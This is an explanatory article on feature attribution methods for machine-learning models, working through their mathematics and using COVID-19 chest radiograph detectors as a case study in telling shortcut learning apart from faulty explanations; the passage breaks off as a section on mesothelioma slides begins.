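# Unexpected feature attributions: telling a model's real reasoning from dataset bias, unfamiliar inputs and faulty explanations

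## What an attribution reports, and four reasons it can look wrong

Feature attribution methods explain a single output of a machine-learning model. An attribution gives each part of the input (a pixel, a word, a column of a table) a score for its effect on that output. For images, software usually overlays the scores on the picture as colours to make an attribution map, often called a saliency map or heatmap. Engineers and researchers use attributions to look for faults in models too complicated to read line by line, including models that classify medical scans. Sometimes the map highlights a region that nobody expected to matter, or a feature gets a negative score where an expert would have predicted a positive one (a sign reversal). The cause may lie in the model, its training data, the particular input or the attribution method, and each needs a different fix.

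Christoph Molnar gives a good example in the textbook chapter *Saliency Maps*. He gave a photograph of a dog beside a book to VGG-16, an image classifier trained on ImageNet to distinguish 1,000 classes. The top answer was "greyhound", with a probability of 35%. Molnar then computed three saliency maps for that answer. Vanilla Gradient and SmoothGrad both highlighted the dog, along with some patches around the book. Grad-CAM highlighted only the book.

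Four explanations fit the Grad-CAM map. Greyhounds may appear in living rooms more often than in fields, so that the model is using household clutter as fair evidence. The training photographs of greyhounds may have happened to include flat rectangular objects, and the model learned that coincidence. A dog posed with a textbook may be so unlike the training photographs that the model's response is close to arbitrary. Or the model may have relied on the dog, and Grad-CAM highlighted the wrong part of the image. Molnar does not choose between explanations of this kind, because checking the map would require a record of what the network used, and nobody has one.

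### Scores, signs and baselines

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) defines an attribution as a list of numbers, one per input feature, each measuring that feature's contribution to the output relative to a baseline. The baseline is a reference input that represents the feature's absence. People assign blame similarly, by asking what would have happened without the supposed cause. Common baselines are a black image for a photograph and a vector of zeros in place of each word for text.

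A positive score means that the feature, at its present value, raises the output above what the baseline would give. A negative score means that it lowers the output. For a classifier, "the output" is the score of one chosen class, so a patch of sky can count for "bird" and against "dog" in the same picture. These readings are exact only for methods with a property called completeness:

$$\sum_i a_i = f(x) - f(x')$$

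Here $f(x)$ is the model's output for the input $x$, $x'$ is the baseline, and $a_i$ is the score of feature $i$. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) states that completeness "grounds the meaning of the magnitude and sign of attributions". Without completeness, a score of 4 is still larger than a score of 2, but neither measures a definite amount of output.

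### How the main methods compute a score

The simplest score is the gradient,

$$a_i = \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i},$$

the rate at which the output rises when feature $i$ increases slightly and everything else stays put. It needs no baseline and describes only small changes around the input. Many maps show its absolute value, which throws the sign away. SmoothGrad averages it over copies of the input with random noise added, because raw gradient maps tend to be speckled.

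The gradient fails as an attribution where the output has levelled off. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate this with a model of one feature, $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$. The output rises from 0 at the baseline, $x = 0$, to 1 at $x = 1$, then stays at 1 up to the input, $x = 2$. The gradient at the input is therefore 0, and the model's only feature gets no credit.

Gradient times input multiplies the slope by the feature's value, $a_i = x_i \, \partial f(x)/\partial x_i$, which amounts to an implicit baseline of zero. It has the same trouble with flat regions. Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, gets round it by averaging the slope along the straight line from baseline to input:

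$$a_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i} \, d\alpha$$

The variable $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the one-feature model, the slope is 1 over half of the line and 0 over the rest, so it averages 1/2. Multiplying this average by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, the full change in output. The method satisfies completeness. Software approximates the integral with a sum over some 20 to 300 steps.

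Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. With features as the players,

$$a_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d - |S| - 1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

$N$ is the set of all $d$ features, $S$ is any group of them that leaves out feature $i$, $|S|$ is the size of the group, and $v(S)$ is the model's output when only the features in $S$ are present. The term in square brackets is the change in output when feature $i$ joins the group. The fraction is the probability that the features in $S$, and no others, come before $i$ when all the features are added in random order. The score is therefore the feature's average contribution over all orders. $v(S)$ is hard to compute because most models cannot run with features missing. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), which introduced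 the widely used SHAP method, defines $v(S)$ as the expected output given the values of the features in $S$. The paper's practical versions of SHAP approximate this by filling in the missing features as if all features were independent of one another. Computing the scores exactly takes $2^d$ evaluations, so for images, software runs only a sample of them.

Masking-based scores dispense with calculus. Occlusion covers a patch $p$ of the image and records the change,

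$$a_p = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus p}),$$

where $x_{\setminus p}$ is the image with that patch replaced by, say, a black square. LIME, another common method, switches many random combinations of patches off and on, and then fits a simple linear model $g$ that predicts the output from the list $z$ of patches left on. It chooses $g$ to minimise

$$\sum_z \pi(z)\,\big[f(x_z) - g(z)\big]^2 + \Omega(g),$$

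where $x_z$ is the masked image, $\pi(z)$ gives more weight to images closer to the original, and $\Omega(g)$ is a penalty on complicated fits. The coefficients of $g$ are the scores. The replacement colour plays the part of the baseline, whether or not the user thinks of it that way.

Grad-CAM, which produced the map of the book, works on a convolutional network, a type of image model whose layers hold stacks of small grids called feature maps. It takes the last convolutional layer and computes

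$$M = \max\Big(0, \sum_k c_k A^k\Big),$$

where $A^k$ is the $k$-th feature map and $c_k$ is the gradient of the class score with respect to that map, averaged over all its positions. Software then stretches the coarse grid $M$ to the size of the photograph. Because the formula sets negative values to zero, a Grad-CAM map cannot show evidence against a class at all.

### A linear example by hand

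Suppose a toy model scores photographs for "dog" from two measurements, the amount of fur texture $x_1$ and the amount of sky $x_2$:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = 2x_1 - x_2 + 1$$

A photograph with $x_1 = 3$ and $x_2 = 4$ scores $6 - 4 + 1 = 3$. The gradient is the weights, 2 and −1, so gradient times input gives $3 \times 2 = 6$ for fur and $4 \times (-1) = -4$ for sky. Integrated gradients from a baseline of $(0, 0)$ gives the same scores because the gradient is constant along the path. Masking the fur lowers the output from 3 to $f(0, 4) = -3$, a drop of 6. Masking the sky raises it from 3 to $f(3, 0) = 7$, so the sky's score is −4. For the Shapley value, fur contributes $7 - 1 = 6$ if it is added before the sky and $3 - (-3) = 6$ if it is added after, so the average is also 6. The fur and sky scores sum to 2, which equals $f(3, 4) - f(0, 0)$, as completeness requires.

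Now let the baseline be the average photograph, with $x_1 = 2$ and $x_2 = 5$. Lundberg and Lee show that a feature's SHAP score in a linear model with independent features is its weight times the difference between its value and its average. Fur gets $2 \times (3 - 2) = 2$ and sky gets $-1 \times (4 - 5) = +1$.

| Method | Baseline | Fur | Sky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | none | 2 | −1 |
| Gradient times input | zero, implicitly | 6 | −4 |
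| Integrated gradients | (0, 0) | 6 | −4 |
| Masking one feature | (0, 0) | 6 | −4 |
| Shapley value | (0, 0) | 6 | −4 |
| Shapley value | average photograph (2, 5) | 2 | +1 |

The sky score has changed sign, although the model and the photograph are the same. Both signs are right, because this picture has more sky than a picture with none, which counts against "dog", but less than usual, which counts in favour.

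The agreement in the middle rows holds for linear models in general. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) proves this for gradient times input, one-at-a-time masking and two methods that pass scores backwards through the network. The methods stop agreeing once features interact. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example $f = \min(x_1, x_2)$ with input $(1, 3)$ and baseline $(0, 0)$. Integrated gradients assigns the whole change to $x_1$ because it is the smaller value all along the line from baseline to input, while Shapley values split the change equally between $x_1$ and $x_2$. The researchers call a preference for either answer "somewhat subjective".

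The disagreement is large in real models. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the mathematics, Sarpong and Commey (2026) cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They interpret such disagreement as informative about the model only when the methods share a baseline and the other choices that determine what the scores mean. In the greyhound example, Vanilla Gradient and Grad-CAM compute different quantities, so the fact that only one highlighted the dog is weak evidence against either.

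### Faithful is not the same as plausible

An attribution is faithful if it correctly reports what the model's output depends on, and plausible if it matches what a human expert expects. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that researchers often confuse the two. They add that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, for instance when a judge relies on one to assess a prediction of reoffending.

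They illustrate the gap with an imaginary explainer for a text model. It highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when the model is wrong. Users would find the highlighted content words more convincing, so they would trust the model more when it was right and make better decisions. But every highlight would misrepresent what the model did.

Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement has no place in testing faithfulness, because anyone who could recognise a faithful explanation by looking would already understand the model and need no explanation. Surprise is a judgement about plausibility, so a surprising map may still be faithful. Molnar tentatively allows readers to reject explanations that obviously make no sense, but on Jacovi and Goldberg's argument the book beside the greyhound does not justify even a tentative rejection.

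The same goes for maps that look fine. Google PAIR's *Searching for Unintended Biases With Saliency*, a 2022 interactive article, includes a cat-and-dog classifier that relies on the animal's colour. Its maps highlight the face and body, as a reader would hope, but don't show that the classifier is using colour. Jacovi and Goldberg also doubt that any method is faithful everywhere, and prefer to ask how faithful it is for a given model, task or region of inputs.

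### The four diagnoses

Sometimes the model does depend on the highlighted region, and the region is legitimate evidence. Sundararajan and colleagues show a photograph of a cabbage butterfly in which integrated gradients marks pixels on the leaf as well as on the insect. They treat the leaf as context that may well contribute to the prediction. A scoring method that rewards maps for staying inside a box around the butterfly would penalize this map even if the model did use the leaf.

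A shortcut, which is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no meaningful connection with the task, produces a map that looks much the same. In Google PAIR's main example, every training photograph of a cat has a watermark in one corner. The resulting model does as well as a normal one on test pictures with the same watermarks, but labels almost everything a dog when the watermarks are removed. You can't tell from the scores alone whether a highlighted feature is like the leaf or like the watermark. You need to know the subject well enough to recognize that butterflies sit on leaves wherever they are photographed, and to know how the data was collected, since the watermark shows only who supplied the pictures.

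An attribution can also look wrong because the input is out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the data on which the model was trained. The model still returns an answer and the method still returns a map, but training constrained neither for such inputs. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) tests whether abnormal maps reveal wrong answers, using 25,554 radiographs from three sites in the United States and Vietnam, with a convolutional network and a vision transformer trained on data from only one of them. The maps shifted between hospitals, but the shifts did not identify the wrong answers. For the convolutional network, the link between a plausible map and a correct answer even reversed from one hospital to another.

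Part of the reason is simple algebra. Many convolutional networks end by averaging each feature map $A^k$ over its $Z$ positions and taking a weighted sum with weights $w_k$ and a constant $b$. The order of the two sums does not matter:

$$\text{class score} = \sum_k w_k \Big(\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{u} A^k_u\Big) + b = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{u}\Big(\sum_k w_k A^k_u\Big) + b$$

The inner bracket on the right is the class activation map at position $u$, before any clipping of negative values. The map is therefore the class score spread over the picture, so it cannot be an independent check on that score.

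Last, the attribution method may be at fault. Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) demonstrate this clearly in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*. They trained an image classifier whose design prevented it from using the lower part of the picture, yet most methods in the Grad-CAM family can give positive scores to that part. Those scores can't measure the model's dependence on the pixels there, because those pixels could not affect its output. Grad-CAM's result for the greyhound seems less reliable in this light, although this doesn't prove that the method failed on Molnar's picture.

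More than one of these diagnoses can be true at once, because they answer different questions: whether the map shows what the model relied on, whether the model should rely on it, and whether the input is of a kind the model was built for. A map that highlights a watermark on a cat photograph accurately shows that the model relies on the watermark, even though the watermark has nothing to do with whether the animal is a cat. Maps can also miss what a model relies on. Google PAIR trained a model on data in which half the cats had watermarks. The model then misclassified many unmarked cats as dogs, and very few of the maps for those errors highlighted the corner where the watermark would have been. Google PAIR sees this as a limitation of the maps, which are poor at highlighting what is missing, but adds that the model may have misclassified those pictures because it was poorly trained, not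 because they lacked a watermark.

*Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, reports a similar exercise with a white square added to the corner of automobile pictures. When the square was present, the peak of the map fell on it in 96% of cases for the gradient and 100% for Grad-CAM. On clean pictures, the peak fell in the same corner, now empty, in 56% and 92% of cases. The textbook therefore prefers Grad-CAM as a detector. Given what Taimeskhanov and colleagues found, a Grad-CAM peak in an empty corner would mean little on its own. It is informative here because a second model, trained without the squares, rarely produced one.

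### Faults in the data, the model and the test input

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, sort faults by where they enter training or prediction. Training picks the parameters $\theta$ that minimise a loss $L(X_{\text{train}}, Y_{\text{train}}; \theta)$ over the training inputs and their labels. Prediction applies the trained model to a new input, $f_\theta(x_{\text{test}})$. A fault can be in the training data, such as a shortcut or wrong labels; in the model, as when a programming error resets some of its weights; or in the test input, which may come from a different population or have been preprocessed differently.

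The scheme covers most of what goes wrong with predictions. An attribution, however, is the result of applying a function $E$ to the model, the input and usually a baseline, $E(f_\theta, x_{\text{test}}, x')$, and the scheme has no category for a fault in $E$ or a poor choice of $x'$. It also has no category for legitimate reliance, since nothing is broken. Adebayo and colleagues do find defective methods, but they identify them by their failure to detect the other faults. They also acknowledge that faults with several causes at once may not fit the scheme.

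Knowing the category of a fault does not tell you whether a map will reveal it. Wrong labels and shortcuts are both faults of the training data, but shortcuts can be far more visible, as Adebayo and colleagues showed in their experiment with planted backgrounds. When they flipped 10% of the labels in a set of bird and dog photographs, the maps for a mislabelled picture looked much like those from a model trained with the right label. The pairs scored between 0.73 and 0.99 on an index of visual similarity where 1 means identical.

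### Four kinds of test

Sundararajan and colleagues wrote that they could not think of an empirical evaluation that would distinguish between the effects of unnatural test images, a faulty model and a faulty attribution method, so they turned to axioms. Investigators trying to explain a particular odd attribution map have had to make do with experiments, which fall into four kinds.

An intervention test changes the highlighted feature and measures whether the output changes as the attribution implies. Covering the watermarked corner of a cat picture makes Google PAIR's biased model switch its answer to "dog", which is direct evidence that the model relies on the watermark. But covering only a small square of the watermark may not change the output, because the rest remains visible. A black box also makes the picture unfamiliar, so Sarpong and Commey warn that a fall in the output may reflect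 the strangeness of the altered picture rather than the importance of what the box hides.

Altering the model tests both the model and the attribution method. The investigator can train a second model without the suspected shortcut and compare the maps, as the textbook did with its white squares. Another option is a randomisation test, which replaces learned weights with random ones and should change a faithful map. Changing the method or its baseline while leaving the model alone shows how much of the oddity comes from that choice, but not which of two conflicting maps to believe.

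The remaining kind of test compares the input with a reference distribution and does not use the attribution map. The reference is either the training data or the operational design domain, which is the stated conditions under which a component is meant to work. A large distance is grounds for suspicion but not proof of an error, because a model can still be right about an unfamiliar input.

### A shortcut that the maps did show

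An unexpected attribution is easier to interpret when the experimenter knows beforehand what the model relies on. Adebayo and colleagues arranged this by cutting birds and dogs out of their photographs and placing every bird on a sky background and every dog in a bamboo forest. They trained a small convolutional network on these pictures, then tested it on skies and bamboo forests with no animals in them. It gave the label that had been paired with the background 97% of the time. This shows, without any attribution map, that the model had learned the backgrounds and that the background alone was enough for it to choose a label. It doesn't show what the model would do with a bird in front of bamboo, where the animal and the background suggest different labels.

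They then tested whether fifteen attribution methods reflected this, using 190 pictures and the same similarity index. Compared with an ideal map that puts all the weight on the background and none on the animal, most methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, two variants of SmoothGrad scored only 0.06 and 0.08, and random noise scored almost zero. Under a more lenient standard, which weights the ideal map by each method's own scores for the empty background, all fifteen scored between 0.78 and 0.98.

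The maps did show the shortcut, so it would have been a mistake to dismiss the bright backgrounds as noise. But the lenient standard partly compares each method with itself, and the two variants that scored worst against the ideal map scored best against the lenient standard, at 0.89 and 0.98. A method that only traced edges would also colour much of a bamboo thicket. The result is convincing because of the 97% figure, which does not depend on the maps.

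Adebayo and colleagues showed 54 participants only a dog-breed classifier's predictions and attribution maps, and asked whether it was ready for sale, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). With gradient maps, the median rating was 2 for a model trained on planted backgrounds and 4 for a normal model. The medians were the same with SmoothGrad, but with integrated gradients both models got a 3. Most participants noticed that the faulty model's maps did not highlight what they expected, but some recommended the model anyway.

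## COVID-19 detectors that looked at the edges of chest radiographs

Adebayo and colleagues deliberately created a shortcut by putting every bird against a sky and every dog in a bamboo forest. In early 2020, several research groups accidentally created a similar shortcut in chest radiographs. They wanted models that could detect COVID-19 where laboratory tests were scarce, but few positive radiographs were public, so they combined positive images from one collection with negative images from another. Their models scored very well. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) investigated what such models had learned. A peer-reviewed version appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021.

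### How the data invited a shortcut

DeGrave and colleagues rebuilt the usual training set. The positive radiographs came from GitHub-COVID, a repository of 408 pictures from journal figures and websites. The negatives were the 112,120 radiographs of ChestX-ray14, all from one hospital of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The two collections differ in ways unrelated to the virus, such as the lettering that marks the patient's left or right side, the arrows drawn for journal figures, and the patient's position. In the combined dataset, these differences all help predict the label.

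Some arithmetic shows how good a shortcut this is. Researchers usually score such models by AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a random positive picture gets a higher score than a random negative one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Of the 408 GitHub radiographs, 312 were positive for COVID-19 and 96 were not. A classifier that recognised only the collection would tie on those 96 and rank every NIH picture correctly:

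$$\text{AUC} = 1 - \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{96}{112{,}120 + 96} \approx 0.9996$$

It could get this score without using the lungs at all.

The researchers assembled a second dataset that they expected to be safer, with both classes from the Valencia region of Spain. Its 96,270 negatives came from a single hospital (the PadChest collection). Its 1,596 positives came from several hospitals over a different period (the BIMCV-COVID-19+ collection), so the label still matched the collection perfectly.

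On each dataset they trained DenseNet-121, a convolutional network common in radiograph research, five times with different random splits. They then tested the networks on unused pictures from the same collections and on pictures from the other dataset. The average AUCs were:

| Training data | Tested on the same collections | Tested on the other dataset |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub and NIH | 0.992 | 0.76 |
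| Valencia | 0.995 | 0.70 |

Measured from the 0.5 of a guess, the networks lost 47% and 60% of their performance.

Such a drop could also have happened because the network was too flexible or because "positive" meant something different in each dataset. Two simpler models had the same problem, which counts against the first explanation. The second was plausible because journal figures tend to show visible pneumonia, while the Valencia labels came from laboratory tests. To check it, the researchers relabelled the Valencia images, counting as positive only those in which a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. The AUC on the other dataset rose from 0.70 to 0.74, a change smaller than the spread between splits. A shortcut is therefore still the best explanation, but these results don't identify which one.

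### What the maps highlighted

To find the shortcut, DeGrave and colleagues used Expected Gradients, which averages integrated gradients over many baselines. They took the baselines from the negative training radiographs, so the scores account for the difference between the model's output for one radiograph and its average output for negative radiographs. For several radiographs, they repeated the calculation with baselines from the other dataset and got similar maps, so the results are less likely to be an artifact of the choice of baseline.

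The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also frequently highlighted the side markers, the arrows and other annotations found only in GitHub-COVID, the edges of the image, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart. In one positive radiograph, the bottom corners had the strongest scores, and in another, only the diaphragm stood out. Radiologists do not routinely use these regions to assess COVID-19.

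Other researchers had noticed that attribution maps for medical classifiers often miss the disease, and had questioned the maps. But DeGrave and colleagues point out that a faithful map will also miss the disease if the model doesn't use it. To distinguish faulty maps from faithful ones, they replaced the highest-scoring 10% of pixels in 100 negative radiographs with pixels from an average picture. The output changed much more than when they replaced random pixels. However, their supplementary text and figure give opposite directions for the change, and even a consistent result would only have shown that the highlighted pixels matter as a group, not that the markers do.

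### Translating and editing the radiographs

The next experiment did not use attribution maps. The researchers trained a CycleGAN, a system in which one network $G$ rewrites negative radiographs to resemble positive ones and another, $F$, does the reverse. Two further networks learn to distinguish the results from real pictures, which pushes $G$ and $F$ to make convincing ones. An additional penalty,

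$$\mathbb{E}_x\,\lVert F(G(x)) - x\rVert_1 + \mathbb{E}_y\,\lVert G(F(y)) - y\rVert_1,$$

discourages unnecessary changes by requiring that a negative picture $x$ or a positive picture $y$ survive the round trip.

The translation made the lungs cloudier or clearer, as a radiologist would expect. It also added and removed side markers and annotations, and changed the brightness of the borders. These changes show how the two classes differ in the data, but not which differences the COVID-19 detectors use. To test that, the researchers ran the detectors on the translated images. The AUC fell from 0.991 to 0.14 for the GitHub and NIH networks and from 0.995 to 0.11 for the Valencia networks. An AUC so far below 0.5 means that the detectors ranked most pairs of positive and negative images in the wrong order, so they can't have relied mainly on anything the translation left unchanged. The test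 doesn't show whether they relied on the lungs or the markers, because the translation changed both.

DeGrave and colleagues edited radiographs by hand. They swapped the side markers between a COVID-positive and a COVID-negative radiograph, and in other negative radiographs they copied the shoulders to the top corners, where shoulders tend to appear in the positive collection. As a control, they made 1,000 random edits of the same size to each radiograph. The model's output $z$ is in log odds and corresponds to a probability of $1/(1+e^{-z})$. The last column is calculated from the published p-values, which equal $(r+1)/(1000+1)$ when $r$ random edits have a larger effect than the real one.

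| Edit | Log odds before | Log odds after | Random edits with a larger effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive picture, marker from the negative one | 10.00 | 4.37 | 0 of 1,000 |
| Negative picture, marker from the positive one | −13.86 | −0.01 | 4 of 1,000 |
| Negative picture, shoulders in the top corners | −11.24 | −4.77 | 4 of 1,000 |
| Another negative picture, same edit | −8.75 | −3.33 | 6 of 1,000 |

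In the second row, a new marker raised the predicted probability of COVID-19 from about one in a million to almost 50%. The other edits also had large effects but did not come close to changing the diagnosis. The positive picture still had a predicted probability of almost 99%.

The random edits address the objection that any pasted patch disturbs the output by making the picture unfamiliar. But a random patch is rarely a bright letter, so another control is more informative. The researchers also swapped markers that the maps had not highlighted, and the log odds moved by less than 0.1, so pasting in a letter was not enough to shift the output. For these pictures, the maps distinguished the markers that mattered from those that didn't. Maps can fail to do this, for example by highlighting a hospital tag that the model ignores.

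This is good evidence, but it comes from a handful of pictures. It shows that the network used markers and shoulder position in those cases, but not how much of the 0.992 came from them. The researchers did not edit the diaphragm or the bottom corners, so the evidence for those regions comes from the maps and, for the borders, from the translation.

### Why a new hospital may not expose the shortcut

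Testing at another hospital revealed the drop in AUC, but DeGrave and colleagues warn that such tests are not a sufficient safeguard. A shortcut will still work at the new hospital if the model can recognise the feature there and the feature is still associated with the disease.

To test recognition, they trained networks to identify the patient's sex and the projection, which is the direction of the X-ray beam. Staff usually take radiographs from back to front, but use the front-to-back projection for patients who are too ill to get into position. The networks still identified both features easily in the other dataset, with AUCs above 0.94.

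According to the paper's summary of its data, some of these cues still go with the disease in the Valencia data and others don't. Front-to-back pictures made up 40% of the negative NIH collection and 26% of the positive GitHub-COVID collection, but 4.7% of the negative Valencia collection and 58.1% of the positive one. The association reverses, so a network that had learned it from the GitHub and NIH data would do worse in Valencia. In both datasets, however, the share of women was 7.7 percentage points lower in the COVID-19 collection than in the negative one. The external test would therefore not reveal that a network relied on sex, although guessing from sex alone gives an AUC of only about 0.54. The position of the shoulders also differed in the same direction in both datasets.

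Some of the remaining 0.76 may therefore also come from shortcuts. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the networks' performance came from genuine signs of disease. That is plausible, but AUC doesn't divide neatly into shares, and they did not measure the lungs' contribution separately.

A shortcut and a loss of accuracy under distribution shift can thus be the same fault seen from two sides. The network learns how often a feature $s$ accompanies the disease $y$ in training, $P_{\text{train}}(y \mid s)$. If $P(y \mid s)$ is the same at the new hospital, accuracy holds up and the fault stays hidden. If it changes, accuracy falls, even when no single radiograph looks unusual. (Detecting unfamiliar inputs one at a time is a different problem.)

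The original data can expose the shortcut when one collection contains both classes. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, 2024) combined negative images from NIH with 342 positive and 193 negative images from GitHub-COVID. A classifier was trained on features from PubMedCLIP, a model that had learned to match medical images with captions. Its accuracy, averaged over the two classes, was 88.6% on the combined data but 75.2% on the GitHub images alone. It classified every NIH image correctly but wrongly flagged 40% of the GitHub negatives as positive, a rough estimate because the test set had only 25 of them.

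Kauffmann and colleagues then computed which pairs of regions made PubMedCLIP represent two positive radiographs as similar, and found that the similarity came from text printed on both. *How overlooked flawed prediction strategies propagate through commonly used machine learning models*, an article from their institute, BIFOLD, attributes the reliance on text to CLIP, the general image model on which PubMedCLIP builds. The researchers did not remove the text from the radiographs to see if the false positives went away. They tested a repair on photographs of trucks, where adding a logo to every picture had cut a CLIP classifier's accuracy from 85.0% to 80.5%. Removing the internal feature maps that responded most to text restored the accuracy to 85.0%.

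### When the map shows disease and devices together

The GitHub and NIH data was an extreme case. In *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models*, Harkness, Frangi and colleagues (2024) trained ten published designs on 20,515 examinations from 25 British hospital centres, with both classes drawn from the same national database. The best model, based on the Xception network, had an AUC of 0.75 on held-out images from that database, 0.78 at a hospital trust in Leeds and 0.71 on a collection from Granada in Spain. These figures are far below 0.99 but varied much less between datasets. The fall in Granada is hard to attribute to shortcuts because the labelling rules also differed. The British labels counted a positive test from 14 days before the radiograph to 28 days after, while the Spanish ones allowed only 24 hours either way.

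The maps for this model were mixed too. Grad-CAM consistently highlighted the lower lungs, where COVID-19 often shows, and the borders of the heart. Finer gradient maps also highlighted heart-monitor wires, breathing tubes and annotations. Harkness and colleagues say these highlights "possibly" represent reliance on shortcuts, and they are right to hedge, because the map would look the same under other explanations. The model may treat a breathing tube as a sign of severe illness, but the tube may also lie across tissue that the model does use, or it may be highlighted because gradients tend to be large at sharp edges.

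The other evidence doesn't settle the question either. Front-to-back radiographs made up 83% of the positive training images and 65% of the negative ones, and the model gave more false positives on them. But patients imaged this way are often sicker, and other lung diseases can resemble COVID-19, so the projection itself may not have caused those errors. Classifying by projection alone would give an AUC of about 0.59, so it can't account for all of the model's performance.

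Harkness and colleagues also retrained the model on pictures cropped to a box around the lungs. The AUC in Leeds fell from 0.78 to 0.77. They suggest that the crop had removed useful shortcuts such as annotations, but AUC varies by about that much between training runs. The crop also left many tubes and wires in view, and the retrained model may have learned different features from the original. A direct test would be to erase the tube from a picture, fill the gap convincingly, and compare the change in output with the effect of erasing similar patches elsewhere.

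Cropping can even make the maps too reassuring. In *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19*, Teixeira, Pereira and colleagues (2021) blacked out everything except the lungs. Their maps had often highlighted the upper corners, where annotations usually appear, but now mostly highlighted the lungs. The F1 score for detecting COVID-19, which combines missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1, fell from 0.94 to 0.83. But a network trained to identify which collection a picture came from still scored 0.78 on the lungs alone, down from 0.93 on full pictures. Differences between collections in brightness, sharpness and processing presumably remain visible inside the lungs, so a map could highlight a plausible region even if the network were relying on those differences.

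### Finding and removing shortcuts since 2025

Editing radiographs by hand is slow, and newer work automates it. *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2025) used an image generator to add a chosen abnormality to a real radiograph while keeping the rest of the anatomy. Radiologists judged 93% of the results realistic, though they were not shown real radiographs for comparison. If a classifier's score for a hernia rises when the edit adds only fluid in the lungs, the classifier may be using general signs of illness as a shortcut. All four classifiers in the study behaved like this. In one, adding a lung mass raised the scores for all the other findings by 20 to 58 percentile points.

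However, the edits sometimes changed more than the researchers intended. For most other abnormalities they asked for, 35–50% of the pictures also showed an enlarged heart, and a classifier that reports one in those pictures is correct. Cooke and colleagues also acknowledge that the generator may leave traces that people cannot see. The CycleGAN experiment may have the same problem.

They then trained a classifier on real and edited pictures together. AUC improved by 3–19% on data from the collections used to build the classifier or the generator, and by 1–11% on outside data for five of the six abnormalities. The new classifier had the opposite fault, though milder. It tended to underestimate other abnormalities when one was present, because each edit had added only one.

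Chest drains are probably the best-known medical shortcut. Doctors insert a drain to treat a collapsed lung, so a model can detect the treatment instead of the disease. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In!*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) cite an earlier network with an AUC of 0.940 on radiographs with drains and 0.770 on those without. For MedCLIP, a newer model trained on images and text, they found a much smaller gap, 0.840 against 0.812. The smaller gap is weak evidence of improvement. The drain labels were automatic, and three of the five "no drain" images they inspected contained a drain. Also, when every image in a group has a drain, its presence does little to help the model rank them, so AUC within the group is a poor measure of reliance on drains.

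Several methods try to remove a known shortcut during training. Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, compared them on handwritten digits, eye scans and chest radiographs, where the task was to detect fluid around the lungs and the shortcut was the patient's sex. Rebalancing repeats the rarer combinations of disease and shortcut until the two are less correlated. Disentanglement splits the network's internal features into a part $z_1$ for the disease and a part $z_2$ for the shortcut, and minimises

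$$L_{\text{class}} + \lambda\, D(z_1, z_2),$$

where $L_{\text{class}}$ is the error in predicting both, $D$ measures the statistical dependence between the parts and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The best models combined the two methods and resisted the shortcut better than rebalancing alone.

A cheaper approach leaves the network's image features alone. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) treats a shortcut as a difference in how common the disease is between groups, and recalibrates the predictions to equalise it. Bayes' rule shows why this could help:

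$$\log\frac{P(y=1 \mid x, s)}{P(y=0 \mid x, s)} = \log\frac{p(x \mid y=1, s)}{p(x \mid y=0, s)} + \log\frac{\pi_s}{1-\pi_s}$$

The first term on the right is the evidence from the image $x$ within group $s$, and $\pi_s$ is the share of that group with the disease. In Pedersen and colleagues' test data, 13.9% of patients labelled as having a drain had a collapsed lung, compared with 7.3% of the others, so the last term doubles the odds for a patient with a drain. Giving both groups the same $\pi_s$ removes this difference. In two sets of experiments on chest drains, the method beat all the alternatives tested by large margins. But it requires labels showing which patients have drains, and those labels are evidently unreliable.

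None of this would fix the Valencia dataset. One collection had no positives and the other had no negatives, so there are no rare combinations for rebalancing to repeat, and the last term in the equation is infinite. The remedy is to collect different data. In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, DeGrave and Janizek recommend that every participating hospital contribute both positive and negative radiographs.

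Their own networks were biased, and the maps showed this faithfully, at least for the markers and shoulders they edited. The maps highlighted those regions because the output depended on them. The bias showed up as lost accuracy only when the networks were tested on radiographs from other sources.

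## Mesothelioma slides: a surprising region that carried real information

The COVID-19 detectors surprised radiologists because they relied on shortcuts, but a region can also be surprising because experts have overlooked useful evidence in it. Mesothelioma is a cancer of the lining of the lungs that pathologists classify from thin slices of tissue, mainly by the shape of the tumour cells. Survival is longest for patients with rounded (epithelioid) cells, shortest for those with spindle-shaped (sarcomatoid) cells, and in between for those with a mixture (biphasic).

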